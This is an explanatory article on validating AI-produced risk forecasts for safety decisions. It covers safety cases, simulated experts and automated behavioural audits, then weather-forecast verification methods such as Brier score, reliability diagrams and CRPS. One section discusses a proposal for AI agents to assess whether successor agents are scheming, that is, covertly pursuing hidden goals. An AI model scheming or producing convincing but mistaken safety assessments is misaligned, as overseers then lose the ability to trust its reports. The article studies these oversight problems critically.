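# Validating AI-produced forecasts for safety decisions when outcomes are slow or rare

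## Forecasts, outcomes and safety decisions

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, made before anyone knows whether it will happen, such as "a 70% chance of rain in York tomorrow". It can also give the probability that a value will fall within a range, such as a 90% chance that a river will crest between three and four metres. The outcome is what observers later find to have happened, and the forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. Verification means comparing a set of forecasts with their outcomes to measure how good the forecasts are. It is routine in weather prediction because weather services issue forecasts every day and collect the observations soon afterwards.

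A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If York stays dry, the 70% forecast may still have been good, because a 70% chance of rain implies that three such days in ten stay dry. A single observation can prove a forecast wrong only if its probability was 0 or 1. Verification therefore needs many comparable forecasts, outcomes that arrive early enough to be useful, and an event defined closely enough that two observers would agree on whether it happened. For rain in York, the definition would specify a rain gauge, a minimum depth of water and a period of hours. AI systems now produce probabilities for questions that fail one or more of these requirements, and some of those probabilities inform judgements about whether a technology is safe enough to use. It is hard to tell whether such forecasts are good because they cannot be verified in the usual way.

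### Four kinds of question

Forecasts of whether it will rain tomorrow can be checked quickly and often. One town provides 365 outcomes a year, and a network of a thousand gauges provides 365,000. A forecaster who habitually overstates the chance of rain can discover this within a season and correct it.

How high the sea will be in 2100 is a question *settled slowly*. Tide gauges and satellites will measure it, but a forecast made in 2026 can't be checked for 74 years, and engineers must choose the height of a sea wall long before then. Even then, there will be only one global figure for that year to check forecasts against, not a series. Many sea-level forecasts also assume a specified path of greenhouse-gas emissions, so if emissions take another path, the measurement in 2100 will not test them. For this reason, Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a study of language models as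 risk estimators, class scenario-based sea-level forecasts with quantities that nobody can ever check directly.

Reactor accidents are *settled rarely*. Every reactor produces an outcome every year, but that outcome is nearly always no accident. Decades of such records can fit a yearly accident chance of one in ten thousand about as well as one in a million. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert that limit to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years, which is far more flight time than testing could accumulate before a new aircraft is certified.

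When accidents are rare, engineers can estimate their probability from the smaller events that lead to them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, divided a catastrophic failure into smaller observable events, gave each a probability and combined them through a logical tree. The resulting estimate depends on the evidence for each event and on the assumption that the tree includes every important way the system could fail.

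Observation never settles the success rate of an attack on a defended target, given assumed skills and defences. If criminals with the assumed skills break into a hospital with the assumed defences, the rate could still be 20% or 90%. Repeating the attack many times would narrow the range, but the hospital repairs the hole and the criminals change their methods, so the next attack happens under different conditions. Lorenz and Fritz add that analysts can re-estimate such a rate indefinitely by varying the assumptions, with no observation from which they could learn that they have it right.

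Sometimes the assumed conditions never hold. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that can solve a particular test task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. Companies may never build a model with exactly that limit.

### Safety cases and overall safety assessments

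A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument must be defensible and specific to a given context. The practice grew out of accidents in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had mostly shown that they followed design rules, and critics objected that this did not push them to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. In a safety case, the developer must make the argument, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to build, license or release the system.

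Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable AI systems and divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Under their example objective, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument might be that the system lacks the capabilities to do such harm. The evidence might include test results, reports from outside experts who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a forecast, made by extrapolation, of how much more capable later enhancements could make the system. The scope specifies who has access, under what safeguards, and how long the argument holds. Critics of safety cases in other industries say that they give a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is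 little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate may take the form of a safety case, a risk report, a compilation of experiments, or the judgement of one person or one AI system. The term can also be extended to other dangers, so that an overall safety assessment is the final judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a system is to be safe.

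Both contain a forecast, because "safe enough" is a claim about what will happen once people use the system. Often the claim comes without a number. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, summed up its assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible". For a later model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models", which ranks two probabilities without giving either. These are still forecasts, but they are harder to check without numbers, since a year without incidents is consistent with "very low" and with almost any other phrase. Murray and colleagues make the same complaint about predictions that risk will rise "significantly". The next year's figures can seldom contradict such a prediction, though they could contradict a predicted tenfold rise in damage.

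A decision to release a system also implies a limit on the probability. Suppose that a company puts the benefit of a deployment at *B* and the loss from a catastrophe at *H*, in the same units, and that it weighs the two by their expected values. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, deployment makes sense only when

*p* × *H* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / *H*.

A company that deploys on these terms acts as though *p* lies below that ratio, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

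Safety decisions can rest on unwritten forecasts that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The outcomes came quickly, and the harm was small enough to learn from. In August 2026 OpenAI acted before seeing an outcome. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run of that kind while it studied model behaviour in smaller runs. The company had to judge how a larger run would turn out without having seen one.

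### How AI-produced forecasts enter safety decisions

Language models already stand in for experts in published risk models. Regulation has raised the demand for such models. Jackson and colleagues describe how, under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI are asked to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, which the Code does not define. Completing one risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used both human and simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, each combining the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine human experts made estimates for one of the models. Simulated experts,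 produced by prompting a language model with invented professional profiles, supplied estimates at scale, and one human expert checked all their estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. Simulated experts have thus been used in research, but using their estimates as a basis for decisions remains a proposal, and Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers for now. Some of the 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also had doubts about simulated experts, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the tool making the estimates has the same basic design as the systems whose risk it estimates.

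AI systems also help to assess other AI systems. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic cited an automated behavioural audit and called the model its most aligned to date on that measure. In such an audit, one model probes the model under test in simulated situations and another scores the replies. A third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, puts the audit at 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An Anthropic system card dated May 28, 2026 includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment" alongside results from automated monitoring. These documents show that AI systems supply and review evidence for a safety verdict, but not that an AI system sets the verdict.

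Bowkis and colleagues examine a proposal that goes further. Many copies of one agent, Agent N, would work with human researchers to estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. If the estimate were good enough, the developer would deploy Agent N+1, which would then help to assess Agent N+2. People would assemble the overall assessment in the early rounds, and the agents would increasingly do so later. Bowkis and colleagues criticise the plan because they think it could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments.

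Weather forecasting uses AI-produced forecasts for everyday public safety more than any other field. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Forecasters in those services can weigh the machine-learned model's output with other models and observations when they decide whether to warn the public of a storm, and they learn within days whether the storm came.

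### One in a thousand or one in a hundred

Suppose a company is about to deploy a new AI system. An AI forecaster that has processed all the evidence puts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year after deployment at 1 in 1,000. A sceptic who has read the same evidence puts it at 1 in 100. Here, a catastrophe means an event in which the system causes at least 1,000 deaths, the size used in the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues.

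The two figures differ by a factor of ten, but the difference does not always affect the decision. Against a limit of one in ten million a year, the AI forecaster's figure is 10,000 times too high and the sceptic's is 100,000 times too high, so the company should not deploy on either figure. The difference matters when the limit lies between the two figures, say at 1 in 300 a year, because the decision then depends on which figure the company believes.

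Waiting a year for the outcome would do little to show which forecast is better. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the AI forecaster's figure and 99% on the sceptic's. An observer who gave the two figures equal credence at the start would favour the AI forecaster's by only 50.2% to 49.8% after such a year. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence against an underlying risk that may be rising. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come only after at least 1,000 people had died. Because a catastrophe is ten times as probable on the sceptic's figure, the same observer would then give that figure about 91% credence.

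The decision can also prevent the forecasts from being tested. If the company believes the sceptic and cancels the deployment, there is no first year to observe, and the question is never settled. If it deploys with stricter safeguards than either forecaster assumed, the first year's outcome comes from a different system than the one they made forecasts about.

Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but a model of AI catastrophe has no such record, and waiting for one would defeat its purpose. Any evidence that favours a probability of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 must therefore come from other sources. The AI forecaster may have a good record on resolved questions, though perhaps none of them concerned an event as rare or as grave. Smaller failures may be frequent enough to provide evidence, if investigators understand well enough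 how they could lead to a catastrophe. Investigators can also test whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another and move in the right direction when the evidence changes, but a forecaster could pass those tests and still be wrong by a factor of ten. They can ask human experts too, though the experts have not observed such a catastrophe either.

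## How weather forecasts are scored

A score is a number that summarizes how forecasts compare with outcomes. Meteorologists have argued since the 1880s about which score to use, because forecasts that contain no information can score well on some of the obvious choices.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tested whether he could forecast tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the weather maps and stated, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favoured tornadoes in the coming hours. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, and as correct if observers reported a funnel cloud inside the district during that period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results in one table:

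| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's percentage was high because tornadoes were rare. A score means little unless it is compared with what a simple alternative, called a *reference forecast*, would have scored on the same occasions.

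Gilbert compared Finley's forecasts with chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he would have hit about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes, but he hit 28. Gilbert considered only the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or observers reported one. He subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the 28 hits and the 123 occasions, which gave a score of (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

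Others scored Finley's forecasts differently. The logician C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (2.6%), for a score of 0.523. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses a later measure and finds a 36% improvement in accuracy over chance. The figures differ because each measure weighs misses and false alarms differently, but all are well above zero. Stephenson's *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (2000) tested whether luck could explain the result. It found that the odds that Finley had forecast a tornado were 45 times as high when one occurred as when none did, which is far too large a difference to be luck. Finley therefore had some skill, which his own percentage did not measure.

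The records of outcomes were also incomplete. Finley had about 800 reporting stations, too few to cover the districts, so a correct forecast counted as a false alarm if nobody reported the tornado. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and Stephenson thinks the sparse network explains most of the excess.

Chance is an easy reference to beat. In 1889 H. H. Clayton argued that people already know the climate of the place where they live, so forecasts have value only when they succeed more often than a statement of well-known climatic facts. He also objected that Gilbert had taken the frequency of tornadoes from the test period itself, when a fair reference would use earlier records. Meteorologists today mostly use the base rate (which they call climatology) or persistence, the assumption that the latest conditions will continue. For any score on which 0 is perfect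 and higher is worse, they then calculate

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference forecast's score).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the reference, and negative for one who does worse.

### The Brier score

Finley gave no probabilities, only a "yes" or a "no". Once forecasters state probabilities, nobody can simply count which forecasts were right. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that verification had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. His own proposal is still one of the most common scores. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences over *N* forecasts:

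*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the difference may look arbitrary, but it makes the score *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *q* but states *p*. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the score will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. The expected score is therefore

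*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's choice of *p* doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*). The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is smallest only when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is *strictly* proper.

Without the square, a forecaster could get a better expected score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose the score were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, and the forecaster believed the chance of rain was 30%. Stating 30% would give an expected score of 0.42, while stating 0% would give 0.30, which is better. The forecaster would do best to round every belief below 50% down to zero. Finley's percentage of correct forecasts creates a similar incentive. Tornadoes followed only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, so he would have raised his percentage by saying "no tornado" on all 100 occasions, even though they were the most dangerous he had found.

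Changing a forecast to improve its score is called hedging. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) call the choice between an honest forecast and a better score the "forecaster's dilemma". They want every measure of overall performance to be proper so that forecasters never face this choice. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) point out in *Verification* that a skill score can be improper even when the score it is based on is proper, so analysts have to choose the reference forecast with care.

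### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single average can't reveal why a forecaster scored badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. In group *k*, the forecaster stated the probability *P*ₖ on *n*ₖ occasions, and the event followed on a fraction *f*ₖ of them. Let *r* be the base rate over all *N* forecasts. Then

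*B* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*),

or, in words,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The proof uses the same algebra as above, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Within one group, the average score is (*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ). Averaging (*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² over the groups gives the reliability term. The average of *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) equals *r*(1 − *r*) minus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate, and that variance is the resolution.

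The reliability term measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event differs between groups of forecasts, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is greatest when the event happens half the time and close to zero when the event almost never or almost always happens.

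Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts of rain, using only two probabilities:

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 0.4. The three terms are:

- reliability = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.005
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04
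- uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205, and averaging the 100 squared differences gives the same figure. A forecaster who stated 40% every day would have scored 0.24. Skill over the base rate is therefore 1 − 0.205/0.24, or about 15%.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical reading of the terms, based on replacing each stated probability with how often it rained when that probability was given, so that 70% becomes 60%. The reliability term is how much this correction improves the score, here from 0.205 to 0.200. Resolution is how much the corrected forecasts beat the base rate, here 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Miscalibration made this forecaster's score only slightly worse. The score is poor mainly because the forecasts did not separate wet days from dry ones very well, and correcting the probabilities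 would not change that.

If it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who states 40% every day is perfectly calibrated. The reliability term is zero, but so is the resolution, and the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, because someone with no understanding of the weather could achieve it using a table of past frequencies, as long as those frequencies did not change.

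The opposite case is a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before every dry day and 10% before every wet one. The Brier score is 0.81, far worse than that of always forecasting the base rate, yet the resolution is the highest possible because each stated probability identifies the outcome. Swapping the two probabilities would produce excellent forecasts.

Finley's results contain a milder version of the same fault. Treating his "tornado" as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0% gives a Brier score of 0.034, nearly twice the 0.018 for a constant forecast of the base rate. But tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.85% of the others. If he had stated those two percentages instead, his score would have been 0.015, a skill of about 14% over the base rate. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who answered Finley soon after Gilbert, proposed a measure of "logical connection" between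 forecasts and events, which gave 0.142 for the same table. The two figures match because, for a table of this kind, Doolittle's formula is algebraically the same as resolution divided by uncertainty.

Pooling forecasts from places with different climates can also inflate resolution, and CAWCR warns that some common measures then overestimate skill. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 70% in another, and a forecaster always states 10% for the dry town and 70% for the wet one. Over equal numbers of days in both towns, the pooled base rate is 40%, the resolution is 0.09, and the apparent skill is 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%. That is more than twice the skill in the worked example, even though the forecaster cannot distinguish rainy days from dry ones in either town. Scoring each town against its own base rate reduces the skill to zero. The same problem arises whenever a test mixes easy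 and hard questions.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In the worked example, the point for 20% lies on the diagonal and the point for 70% lies below it, at 60%, because the forecaster overstated the chance of rain.

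The pattern of the points helps show what is wrong with the forecasts. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high throughout. A line of points that crosses the diagonal at a flatter slope indicates overconfidence, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen less often than that and events given a 10% chance happen more often. A steeper line indicates underconfidence, and a horizontal line means the forecasts have no resolution. Most diagrams also include a small bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability, which shows *sharpness*, the tendency to state probabilities far from the base rate. Sharpness doesn't depend on what actually happened, so sharp forecasts can still be inaccurate.

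Wilks's *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts* applies such a diagram to US temperature outlooks for six to ten days ahead, issued from 2001 to 2012. Each outlook gave probabilities for below-normal, near-normal and above-normal temperatures, categories defined from past records so that each had a long-run frequency of one third. On about 144,000 occasions, the forecasters had no reason to depart from those frequencies and gave each category a probability of one third, but temperatures were below normal only about a quarter of the time. Wilks links this to the warming trend, because the 30-year averages that defined "normal" lagged behind it. A forecaster who only repeats the base rate can therefore lose calibration if the base rate changes.

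Points also fall off the diagonal by chance. If the true chance of rain is 70% on each of 50 independent days, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and will fall between roughly 57% and 83% in about 95% of such samples. The 60% in the worked example is inside that range, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 30 or fewer wet days in about one sample out of twelve. With 1,000 days in the group, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the same ten-point gap would be clear evidence of overforecasting.

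Squared gaps can't cancel each other out, so chance alone almost always keeps the reliability term above zero in a small sample. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated 20% and 70% on 50 days each, the term would average (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3)/100 = 0.0037. The measured value of 0.005 is only slightly larger, so the example is little evidence of miscalibration. Rain also tends to come in spells, which makes the days less independent and the chance variation larger than these figures suggest.

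Grouping causes further trouble when forecasters use many different probabilities, because an analyst has to decide where each group begins and ends. Loveday and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the groups produced drastically different diagrams. Siegert estimated the calibration of 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Sorting the forecasts into five groups gave a reliability term of 0.022, while fitting a smooth curve to the same data gave 0.010. Some of the groups held only four forecasts, too few to estimate a frequency reliably.

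Loveday and colleagues recommend a newer method in which the analyst does not choose the groups. It puts the forecasts in order of stated probability and merges neighbouring ones whenever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises. Two analysts with the same data will therefore draw the same diagram. But the method does not supply the missing outcomes, so a diagram based on 27 summers is still limited by the small amount of data.

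### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes its negative logarithm. A forecaster who states *p* scores −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, and lower is again better. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. A forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects

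−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). It is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*.

The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. The worst Brier score for a single forecast is 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores infinity, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. Kolassa gives an example of 64 forecasts with a Brier score of 0.199, about 20% better than always forecasting the base rate. Two of the events that happened had been given a probability of zero, so the logarithmic score for the same forecasts is infinite.

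Whether that is too harsh depends on how the forecast is used. Loveday and colleagues connect scores with *decision thresholds*, the probabilities at which people act. A city might cancel its fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%, while an airport might act at 5%. The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0 to 100%, and the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near either end. The two scores can therefore rank forecasters differently, although both are proper.

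Limits on catastrophic risk are very close to zero, where the choice of score matters a great deal. Of the two forecasters who disagreed about a catastrophe, one put the probability at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100. If 1 in 100 is correct, the forecaster who gave the lower figure has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than the other's, but an expected logarithmic score about 25% worse. The Brier score therefore barely penalizes a tenfold understatement that could reverse a decision to deploy. Both scores require outcomes, however, which rare events seldom provide.

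### Scoring an ensemble

Many weather forecasts predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than a yes-or-no event. Weather services commonly produce them with an *ensemble*, a set of model runs that start from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere's current state. If 15 of 50 runs produce a temperature below freezing, the ensemble implies a 30% chance of frost before any correction. The spread of the runs should indicate how uncertain the forecast is.

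A *rank histogram* tests that spread. Each day, an analyst sorts the ensemble's values from lowest to highest and records where the observed value falls among them. With 50 runs there are 51 possible places, including below the lowest run and above the highest. If the observation behaves like another run, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 51, so over many days the histogram will be flat and the observation should fall outside the whole ensemble on 2 days in 51, or about 4%.

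Departures from flatness have standard readings:

- A U shape means that too many observations fall at or beyond the edges, so the ensemble is too narrow and its forecasts are overconfident.
- A dome means that the ensemble is too wide.
- A slope means that the ensemble is biased, for instance too cold if the observations pile up at the warm end.

A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. Siegert notes that unreliable ensembles can produce one, because different faults on different days can cancel out. In a stable climate, an ensemble of temperatures drawn at random from past Januaries would also give a flat histogram every January, but like a forecast that always states the base rate, it would contain no information about the particular day.

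The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, measures calibration and sharpness together. For an ensemble, it is

CRPS = (average distance between the runs and the observation) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of runs),

where the pairs include each run with itself. Suppose that three runs give 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the observed temperature is 13. The distances to the observation are 3, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.67. The average distance over all nine ordered pairs of runs is 1.78, half of which is 0.89. The CRPS is therefore 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 12 degrees has no spread, so its CRPS is just its error, 1 degree. An ensemble of 6, 12 and 18 degrees would score 1.67, since its runs are scattered more widely than the error warranted.

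Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give an equivalent definition that connects the CRPS with the Brier score. For every temperature *x*, the ensemble implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the observed value *y* will be at or below *x*. The squared error of that probability is a Brier score for a yes-or-no event, and the CRPS adds these up over all temperatures:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if *y* is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is proper too, and it comes in the units of the forecast, so a reader can interpret it in degrees.

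Siegert's summer forecasts show how much a skill score depends on the reference forecast. With its average warm bias removed, the 24-run ensemble had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees for mean European summer temperature. A forecast made from the range of all 27 summers scored 0.215, which gives the ensemble a skill of about 36%. But European summers were warming, so a forecast based on the previous summer scored better, at 0.179. Against that reference, the ensemble's skill falls to about 23%. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with whatever people would use if they did not have it, which in a changing climate is seldom the long-run average.

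### Quality and value

A forecast can score well without helping anyone. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. *Quality* is agreement between forecasts and what happened, and all the scores above measure it. *Value* is the benefit people gain by using the forecast in their decisions.

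Proper scores encourage forecasters to publish the probabilities they believe, but institutional practices can lead them to publish different ones. In much of tropical Australia in summer, when the chance of rain exceeds 34%, the Bureau of Meteorology's forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%. Loveday and colleagues explain that this makes a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. The published probability may therefore reflect a rule about icons rather than a forecaster's estimate of the chance of lightning.

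A forecast's quality can also differ from its value to users. CAWCR's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but gives people no new information. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would score badly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster preparing a public warning might find it very useful.

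The value of a forecast depends on the user's costs. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete at a cost *C*, and loses *L* if rain falls on uncovered concrete. Covering it saves money on average when the probability of rain exceeds *C*/*L*. Three builders, each with a possible loss of £1,000, use the 100 forecasts from the worked example and treat the stated probabilities as correct. Without the forecasts, each would either always cover the concrete or never cover it, whichever is cheaper at the base rate of 40%.

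| Cost of covering | Acts above | Total cost using only the base rate | Total cost using the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10% | £10,000 (always covers) | £10,000 |
| £300 | 30% | £30,000 (always covers) | £25,000 |
| £650 | 65% | £40,000 (never covers) | £42,500 |

The forecasts save the second builder £5,000 but save nothing for the first, who covers the concrete every day regardless. They cost the third builder money, who covers it whenever the forecast is 70%, even though rain follows only 60% of those forecasts and covering is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 65%. The small miscalibration that worsened the Brier score by 0.005 harms only users whose thresholds lie between 60% and 70%, but for them it matters more than the forecaster's overall skill.

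When missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, CAWCR accepts that forecasters may be justified in deliberately forecasting it too often. This can be sensible for yes-or-no forecasts, because the forecaster has to pick one threshold for everybody. It is unnecessary for probability forecasts, because the airport can act when the chance of fog reaches 5% without the forecaster inflating the probability for everyone else.

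In theory, Finley's tornado forecasts had more value than their percentage of correct forecasts implied. Suppose that protecting a district costs 0.05 units and would prevent one unit of loss if a tornado struck. Without forecasts, 51 tornadoes would cause 51 units of loss. People who acted on Finley's 100 tornado forecasts would have paid 5 units for protection and lost 23 to the tornadoes he missed, for a total of 28. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right more often but prevented no loss. The calculation assumes, though, that people receive a warning in time and know how to protect themselves, and Stephenson cautions that Finley's skill does not imply his forecasts were useful to anyone. In 1890 a writer named Nichols proposed testing the Signal Service's rain forecasts more strictly, by comparing the results of decisions based on them with the results people would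 have achieved from experience and a look at the sky.

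## How weather forecasts are corrected against outcomes

Weather services score each forecast against the observed weather, mainly so that they can correct errors in later ones. If a service's overnight temperature forecasts for York have been 1.5 degrees too cold on average for the past month, adding 1.5 degrees to tonight's forecast will probably improve it, even if nobody knows what causes the error. Tomorrow's observation will help to show whether it did. The US National Weather Service checks its forecasts in this way across the country. *Verification of National Weather Service forecasts of maximum/minimum temperature* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) describes a programme that had by then routinely checked the service's forecasts of temperature, rain, snow, wind and visibility for about 30 years.

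A weather service can correct the model that produces its forecasts, or it can correct the model's output. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does both. ECMWF (2026) reported that errors in its night-time temperature forecasts varied with region and season. Its scientists retuned a setting that controls how much water trees and other tall plants release into the air, which improved the forecasts substantially in tests, and they plan to include the new value in a later version of the model. Changes like this take months or years, whereas a service can update its correction to the output every day.

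### Correcting an ensemble with a regression

Statistical correction of a model's output is called *post-processing*. One common method, ensemble model output statistics, comes from Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. It corrects two common faults of ensembles, which tend to be biased and to have too little spread. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) gives a simple version. Let *m* be the mean of the ensemble's temperatures and *s* their standard deviation, which measures their spread. The method replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that has

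mean *μ* = *a* + *b* × *m*

standard deviation *σ* = √(*c*² + *d*² × *s*²).

The coefficients *a* and *b* shift the mean. The coefficient *c* adds the same amount of uncertainty every day, and *d* controls how much the corrected spread depends on the ensemble's spread. If the ensemble's spread is unrelated to the size of its errors, *d* will be close to zero.

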